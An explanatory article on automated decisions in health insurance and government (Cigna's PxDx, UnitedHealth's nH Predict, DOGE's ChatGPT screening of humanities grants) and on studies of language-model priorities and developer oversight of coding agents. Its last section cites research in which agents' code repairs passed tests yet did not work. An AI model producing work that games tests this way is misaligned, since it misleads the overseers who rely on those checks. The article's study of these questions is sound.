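PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is software that checks bills for tests and treatments patients have already had. Cigna drew up a list of procedures and the diagnoses for which it would pay for each one. The software compares the procedure and diagnosis codes on each claim with this list. Cigna automatically pays the claims that match and sends the rest in batches to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims.

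Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these batches electronically without opening any patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. The patient then received a letter in the doctor's name, which could say that the treatment was not medically necessary. Patients could appeal the denial.

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 100 hours of work in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

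These times are strong evidence that the doctors approved denials without examining the files. Even if the true average were 50 times longer, they would have had only a minute for each file. But the times don't show that the denials were wrong, since a good list would produce correct denials however quickly the doctors approved them.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Cigna also said the review never denies anyone care because it happens after treatment. The Hospitalist reported that when customers sued, Cigna said it used technology to verify the coding on some common, low-cost procedures. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that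 PxDx is an "algorithm".

Cigna's account and the doctors' account may both be partly true, because a list that speeds up claims that match it can also be used to reject the others. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved, and Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the number of denials.

If PxDx only checks codes, a doctor has little to examine. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, also has an automated system that rejects wrongly coded claims, but it does not use that system to reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna's letters, however, gave a medical reason. If PxDx had found only mismatched codes, Cigna could have said so and asked the patient's doctor to correct the code or explain the test.

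### A saving that depended on not reading the file

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the development of PxDx, explained its economics to ProPublica. Under the usual procedure, a nurse and then a doctor looked at a claim before Cigna denied it. Former executives said this review could cost a few hundred dollars, which made it cheaper to pay small bills than to review them.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It had been paying for every such test without looking at the file. Officials estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review cost more than that, reviewing every denial would have cancelled out the savings. Cigna's presentation acknowledged that the denials would create "a negative customer experience", but the company added the test.

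Muney said the list was meant to stop payment for unnecessary or harmful care, and that reviewing every denial by hand would make medicine more expensive. This is a reasonable defence of denying a test that never helps with a particular illness. It is weaker when a test's value depends on the patient's symptoms or history, which the codes may not record. PxDx checks whether two codes belong together, but doctors and patients want to know whether the test made sense for this person. Cigna's monthly scorecards for medical directors showed how quickly they cleared PxDx cases.

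A doctor who reads the patient's file may not make a better decision either. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

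### From an estimate to a last day of cover

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth used it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare. The government pays these plans a fixed amount per member, so they gain when members use less care. In traditional Medicare, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation, cost about $14,650 in 2022. Thirty days of home visits cost about $1,907.

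*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, uses internal documents to show how the tool fits into a patient's care. While the patient is in hospital, a naviHealth care coordinator enters her details into the tool, which compares her with similar past patients and estimates how much care she will need. She then moves to a nursing facility or goes home. Medical directors and care coordinators both take part in the insurer's decision to stop paying for a stay. The insurer then sends the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which she can appeal.

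In one case from 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the tool estimated that a patient would need 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, the denial came on the 17th day. One such match could be a coincidence, but even an accurate estimate makes a poor deadline. Suppose five similar patients need 9, 12, 14, 18 and 30 days, an average of 16.6. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, one patient loses a day of care she needs and another loses 13.

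UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need, and says the company bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. In a presentation from January 2022, a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the tool did not decide whether patients could enter a facility, and that the presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise.

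The tool could still determine many decisions without formally making them. The Senate report cites articles by the health news site STAT, which reported that UnitedHealth's performance goals for staff included keeping closely to the algorithm's recommendations. If that is right, a coordinator who thought a patient needed another week had a reason not to ask for it. The subcommittee relied on press reports for this point and remarked that such informal pressure rarely appears in official documents.

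### What the Senate figures can show

The subcommittee obtained figures on prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before it pays for treatment. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all kinds of care barely changed, rising from 7.3% to 7.6%. In 2022, CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, also denied post-acute care at about three times its overall rate, and Humana denied it at more than 16 times its own overall rate.

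These figures don't measure the effect of nH Predict. They count refusals to admit patients, but the main complaint about the tool is that it cuts stays short. The post-acute total also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool. UnitedHealth also says it first used nH Predict in July 2019, well before most of the rise. The rise fits better with naviHealth taking over the management of post-acute care in 2021, which brought new staff and procedures as well as software.

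UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software, including a model that sorted requests into those to approve automatically and those to send to a human. In early tests, staff worked faster and denied more requests. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the extra denials came from evidence against coverage that the first review had missed. That may be true, but the company could only know whether decisions had improved overall if it also looked for missed evidence in patients' favour.

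Documents from CVS give the clearest evidence of the financial incentive to deny care. In October 2022 CVS estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. It credited 225,000 denials with saving $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. A manager judged on savings would gain far more from a tool that helped staff find reasons to deny than from one that sped up approvals.

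### Why a high reversal rate is not an error rate

The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege that the tool is wrong more than 90% of the time, because more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. ProPublica reported that, according to the chair of a House committee, members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of prior authorisation, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. But the patients who appeal are not typical, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

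Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, and patients appeal 1,000 of them and win 800. Even if every appeal reaches the right result, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 800 (8%), if all the unappealed ones were right, to 9,800 (98%), if they were all wrong.

Narrowing that range requires reviewing a sample of all denials. The Inspector General of the federal health department did this for requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019, and found that 13% should have been approved. In the example, this would mean 1,300 wrong denials, 500 of which nobody challenged. A reversal rate of 80% is therefore compatible with an error rate of 13%. The Inspector General's figure covers many insurers and all kinds of care. Post-acute stays were among the most likely to be wrongly denied, so the error rate for nH Predict's patients could be higher.

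An insurer may also reverse a denial that it still thinks was right. The health-policy organisation KFF explains in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* that if an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer. Losing there can lower the plan's official star rating, so the insurer may be better off reversing the denial itself.

Few people appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so even if every appeal succeeded, it would keep the savings on the other 95%. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those it would have to overturn. An internal email described the aim as "making the correct decision early in the process". That would be welcome if the company corrected its mistakes whether or not patients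 were likely to appeal. If it corrected only the denials likely to be appealed, its reversal rate would fall, but the 500 unchallenged mistakes in the example would remain.

### The lawsuits by late 2026

By August 2026 no court had decided whether either insurer's use of its system was unlawful. The rulings so far settle which claims can continue and what evidence the companies must hand over.

In the California case over PxDx, the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). On 31 March 2025 the judge dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits and the remaining claims of three plaintiffs. He agreed with Cigna that these three had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper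 claim denial lawsuit*). Patients evidently cannot easily tell what process produced a denial letter.

Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) sets out a timetable proposed by both sides, under which the plaintiffs would ask by 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of customers and written arguments on that request would continue until March 2027. In a similar case under way in Connecticut, Cigna argued that the plaintiffs had relied on a "misleading" news article and misunderstood how the company denies claims, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023).

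In February 2025 the judge in the Minnesota case over nH Predict ruled that federal Medicare law barred several of the claims but let the plaintiffs sue for breach of contract. UnitedHealth wrote in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the plaintiffs can argue that it broke this promise by using artificial intelligence instead. They could win without proving that the tool's estimates were poor, because the case is about who made the decisions.

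UnitedHealth objected to some of the plaintiffs' requests for evidence, saying they rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The magistrate judge left that question for later in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). She ordered the company to produce documents on the tool's goals, on whether it was designed to replace doctors, on the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, and on how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommend care. These documents could show whether STAT's account of the performance goals is right. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the tool's source code, data or medical guidelines.

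UnitedHealth has since asked to add the defence that courts may not award damages that would in effect change prices set under government regulation. The plaintiffs opposed this in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (August 2026), arguing that the company had missed the deadline by more than a year.

### What the rules ask for beyond a signature

Many states already required a doctor's review when these cases became public. California's regulations called for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. A former Cigna executive recalled that colleagues thought PxDx might fall into a legal grey zone, but that the company's lawyers approved it.

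Medicare tightened its rules from January 2024. Medicare Advantage plans may now use their own coverage criteria only where traditional Medicare's are not fully established, and may refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet Medicare's criteria for it. A February 2024 memo allowed plans to use artificial intelligence to help predict a length of stay, but said they must decide medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances. A plan that ended cover on day 17 because the average stay was 16.6 days would break this rule. The Senate report objects that the memo did not tell plans how to keep the prediction from influencing the person who assesses those circumstances.

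California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that insurers use to review care, including after treatment, so it would not matter whether PxDx counts as an algorithm. The tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and it may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician who is competent in the medical issue may do that, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, which a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds has not done.

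Other states have followed. Texas has barred automated systems from making a denial, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment. Federal law overrides most state laws of this kind for Medicare Advantage and for employers that fund their own health plans.

### Can a regulator tell whether anyone read the file?

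California's regulators can inspect the software under SB 1120, but inspecting it won't show them what a doctor did before signing a denial. They would also need the insurer's logs of how long she spent on each file and how many denials she signed at once. Cigna's spreadsheets were enough to show what its doctors were doing, but they became public only because journalists obtained them.

For nH Predict, a regulator could compare the date of each notice with the date the tool predicted. If similar patients need from 9 to 30 days but most of their notices arrive within a day of the estimate, staff are probably following the estimate. The regulator would need the predictions as well as the decisions. When Medicare was preparing reporting rules that apply from 2026, commenters asked it to make insurers disclose what software and which people were involved in each decision. Medicare replied that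 the benefit did not justify the extra work.

The totals that insurers already report can hide large changes in particular types of care. UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate rose by 0.3 percentage points while its rate for post-acute care more than doubled. In August 2024 Medicare proposed collecting figures for each type of service, which would help auditors decide where to look. It has also planned audits of plans that serve about 88% of Medicare Advantage members, with doctors rechecking some denials. Audits in 2015 found clinically inappropriate denials in 56% of the contracts they examined, but did not stop the problem. Many criteria for post-acute care are vague, such as whether an illness is "complex enough", so an auditor has to read the whole file to tell whether a denial was wrong.

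Strict enforcement would probably lead to fewer small denials rather than more careful ones. If a proper review costs $200, an insurer has no reason to do one to save $135. It would go back to paying for some unnecessary tests, as Cigna did before PxDx, and customers would bear part of the cost through their premiums. But nursing stays are worth thousands of dollars, so the cost of having a doctor read the file is a poor excuse for not doing it.

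## Language models as advisers and screeners

Cigna's PxDx worked from the company's own list of procedures and diagnoses, but an organisation that asks a language model for advice usually has no such list. A language model is software that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. The same model may draft a letter, rank suppliers and screen grant applications, and nobody writes an objective function for each task. The priorities in the model's advice come partly from its training and partly from the prompt, the text that a user types in.

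The developer first trains a base model to continue text of all kinds. In alignment training, the developer then trains the model further towards chosen goals, such as safety, honesty and avoiding harm. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes three levels of control over the result. The vendor controls the training, the organisation that buys the service sets up prompts and workflows, and the employee asks the question and judges the answer. The maker of the health-care score could repair it by predicting illness as well as cost, but a firm that rents a commercial language model has no label to replace and can't undo the vendor's training.

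### Which stakeholders come first

Park gave a model eight management decisions, including how to cut costs, whether to pay a dividend and how to respond to a crisis. For each, the model had to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability. In the cost-cutting case, shareholders asked for aggressive cuts, employees for no layoffs and customers for the same quality of service. The prompt did not favour any of them.

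The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one that Meta publishes in versions from before and after alignment training. Park asked each version about each decision 50 times, which gave 400 rankings per version.

| | Before alignment training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Average rank of shareholders | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Average rank of customers | 2.88 | 1.88 |

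Employees also rose in the ranking. The two versions share the same design and received the same prompts, so the later training must have caused the change. The new order could be a side effect of training the model to be helpful and follow instructions, rather than a decision by anyone at Meta that customers matter more than shareholders.

Park also argues that training did not make the rankings more balanced. First place earns 5 points and last place 1, and dividing by the total of 15 turns the points into weights. The imbalance is the sum of the absolute differences between the average weights and an equal share of 0.2 each. It fell only slightly, from 0.316 to 0.300. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because every individual ranking gives the groups unequal weights and has an imbalance of 0.4. The average can approach zero only if the rankings contradict one another. The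 figures show that both versions ranked the groups fairly consistently, but in different orders.

### How far pressure moved the advice

Park did not test whether prompts could change the stakeholder rankings. The evidence on prompts comes from a separate experiment with 20 two-option decisions, which also covered OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In one decision, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the contamination, or halt production and find the source. In each pair, one option (here, halting production) fitted the principles that vendors publish for their models.

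Park first asked each question neutrally, then added context that stressed duty to shareholders, a financial crisis or pressure from competitors. A reversal means the model favoured the vendor-consistent option at first but chose the other in most of its 50 answers with the added context.

| Model | Decisions where it first favoured the vendor-consistent option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
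| Llama before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Neither commercial model reversed on any question of physical safety or honesty. On harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed in 7 of 9 cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 9. A company that chooses a vendor therefore also chooses, probably without knowing it, which trade-offs its adviser will reverse on.

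To measure how firmly a model holds a position, Park uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If a model chooses an option with probability p under a neutral prompt, its distance from an even split is

distance = −½ ln(4p(1 − p))

The distance from an even split is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61, about three times as far, when p is 99%. For the aligned version of Llama, some kind of pressure reversed two of the four decisions that started closest to an even split and none of the nine that started furthest away.

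Park's conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem goes further than the evidence. The added contexts described pressure on the company, and Park deliberately kept the prompts simple. A company that gave the model an explicit rule for weighing safety against cost might get different advice. The base model's flexibility is also partly due to how close its choices were to an even split. On the ten decisions that counted, it had chosen the vendor-consistent option only 58% of the time on average, so a slight shift, or chance alone, could change which option it chose most often. A manager at the food factory might also welcome an adviser whose answer stays the same when bankruptcy is near.

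### Who gets the kidney

Transplant researchers have asked people to choose between patients and inferred their priorities from the answers. The same questions can reveal a model's priorities. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions that earlier researchers had put to people. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each question described two patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney.

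When one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90% of people typically agreed on whom to choose, and the models made the same choice. People and models differed when the choice involved a trade-off. In one experiment, 289 people compared eight kinds of patient who differed in age, drinking and general health, and the researchers ran each model 30 times on the same 28 pairs. People generally gave age more importance than drinking, while many models did the opposite. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people made exceptions, for example when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. A rule like DeepSeek's does not trade one goal against another, because no advantage in health can make up for being older.

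In another set of contested cases, with answers from 150 people, the models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours he would work afterwards, and less to how long he had waited.

The models also gave much more uniform answers than people. On 14 questions that the researchers put to each model 60 times, the models gave their less common answer between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% for people. People can disagree with one another while each feels certain, so this gap doesn't prove that models are less hesitant than a person. To test hesitancy, the researchers added an option to flip a coin. People chose it across nearly all the questions, but the models rarely did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, chose it much less than people. The models remained decisive when the extra option read "Both patients deserve the kidney" or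 "I need more information".

Uniform answers are valuable because two patients in the same position should get the same result. But signs of uncertainty help reviewers. The loan evaluators mentioned earlier did better when they treated inconsistencies in an algorithm's output as a cue to overrule it, and a model that expresses equal confidence in easy and hard cases gives no such cue.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Training raised the share of those people's other decisions that the best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted correctly from 58.0% to 76.7%. When coin flips were allowed, the trained models chose them more often, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

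An organisation that runs its own model can therefore change the priorities in the model's advice. Park's study does not cover this case. It is less clear whether the organisation should use a language model for such a decision. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient, predicted 77.6% of the same choices and is far easier to inspect.

Neither study includes a model from 2026, and the stakeholder rankings come from one small model. Further training changed that model's ranking so much that the results are a poor guide to what a current model would recommend. Park advises organisations to repeat such tests whenever a vendor updates its model.

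### The question that government staff put to ChatGPT

In April 2025 the American government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in history, literature and philosophy. The president had ordered agencies in January to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and in February to cut spending. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, ran the grant review. McMahon (2026), the federal judge in the resulting lawsuits, uses emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct what they did in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

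NEH staff had already rated grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium or low for DEI and related subjects, or as "N/A" if they saw no connection. Fox used ChatGPT to look for connections in the N/A grants, which numbered 1,162 according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a filing by one side in the case. He submitted each project's short description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters that began with yes or no and gave a brief explanation.

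The prompt did not define DEI, and Fox accepted that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The prompt also set a very low threshold. One of the January orders concerned organisations paid to "provide or advance" DEI programmes, and a book about racial violence can relate to DEI without advancing any programme. ChatGPT received only the project description, not the application or the experts' reviews. Every "yes" also contradicted the NEH employees' rating of the same project, so those answers most needed checking.

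ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry won over city governments. It also answered yes for a plan to digitise old anatomy books with paper flaps, on the grounds that this would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". A definition might have prevented these odd answers but left many other labels in place. ChatGPT also flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in 1873, and Fox testified that the label was right because the film focused on a particular race.

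McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have produced reasons because the repeated question implied that the user wanted them. That is possible, but ChatGPT did not always answer yes, since the American Council of Learned Societies counts about 400 grants that neither ChatGPT nor NEH staff had flagged.

Those 400 grants also show that a "no" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the NEH ratings into a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. He and Cavanaugh then treated the rest as wasteful unless they matched the administration's priorities, and spared only about 40 grants. A "yes" did prevent NEH leaders from proposing that a grant be spared. Otherwise, ChatGPT seems to have supplied reasons for cancellations that would mostly have happened anyway, much as some judges cite a risk score after they have made up their minds.

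### The chairman's signature

DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed in the signature of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, and sent them from an account outside the agency. McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. McMahon finds that McDonald's only part in sending the letters was letting DOGE use his name.

He had looked at the list, however. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that projects should keep their money if the stated reason showed no DEI component. He added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. When questioned later, he agreed that several of ChatGPT's explanations made no sense.

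Cigna's doctors could have refused to sign, but they signed without opening the files. McDonald read some of the entries and objected, but he could not stop the grant cancellations. The two men who could stop them had never administered grants. Cavanaugh testified that they read only the short descriptions, which he considered thorough, and not the applications. Under European guidance on human review, the same person should have both competence and authority, but in the grant cancellations different people had them.

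The government said the review lawfully carried out the president's orders and brought spending into line with a new administration's priorities. It said McDonald had made the final decision, and that disputes over cancelled grants belonged in a court that hears contract claims. It also argued that if anyone had classified projects by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. McMahon replied that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project".

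She had already suspended the cancellations in 2025, and on 7 May 2026 she ruled against the government. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by penalising viewpoints, that they breached the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not require it to pay the money at once, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the NEH has begun restoring the grants.

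The ruling does not forbid agencies from using a language model to screen grants. Fox had also searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality", and a list made only from such searches would have raised the same constitutional objections.

The grant holders' letters did not mention ChatGPT and referred only in general terms to the agency's priorities and the president's agenda. The first 27 documents the government gave the court did not mention AI either. After McMahon found that set incomplete, the government produced about 3,700 more, which revealed the prompt.

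### How software developers check an agent's work

Court cases can show how people reviewed a model's output, but they arise only when something has gone badly wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) covers ordinary work. It reports interviews with 17 developers who use software agents, which are language-model systems that plan a task and write and change code themselves. Thirteen of the developers had programmed for at least seven years, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

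The developers oversaw agents by setting limits before a task began, working out a plan with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Discussions of human oversight usually focus on the last two. The NEH case suggests that setting limits beforehand can matter more, because Fox could have defined DEI and tried the prompt on a few familiar projects before he ran it on more than a thousand.

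Developers found code written by agents hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is sensible if the tests are good, but Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research in which agents' repairs passed the tests and still did not work. A passed test is a proxy for working code, so a developer who relies on it has checked something, though perhaps not whether the code works. Measuring time per case revealed a lot about Cigna's doctors, but it would not reveal this habit.

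Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The developers were experienced and understood the tools, so a hurried official seems likely to take shortcuts too. The study can't establish that, because it records what 17 people said about their work and does not count the errors they caught or missed.

Public officials also lack some of the checks that programmers have. When code fails, the developer often gets an error message and has to fix the problem. An office that wrongly cancels a grant gets no such signal, and the scholar who loses her income may never learn why.
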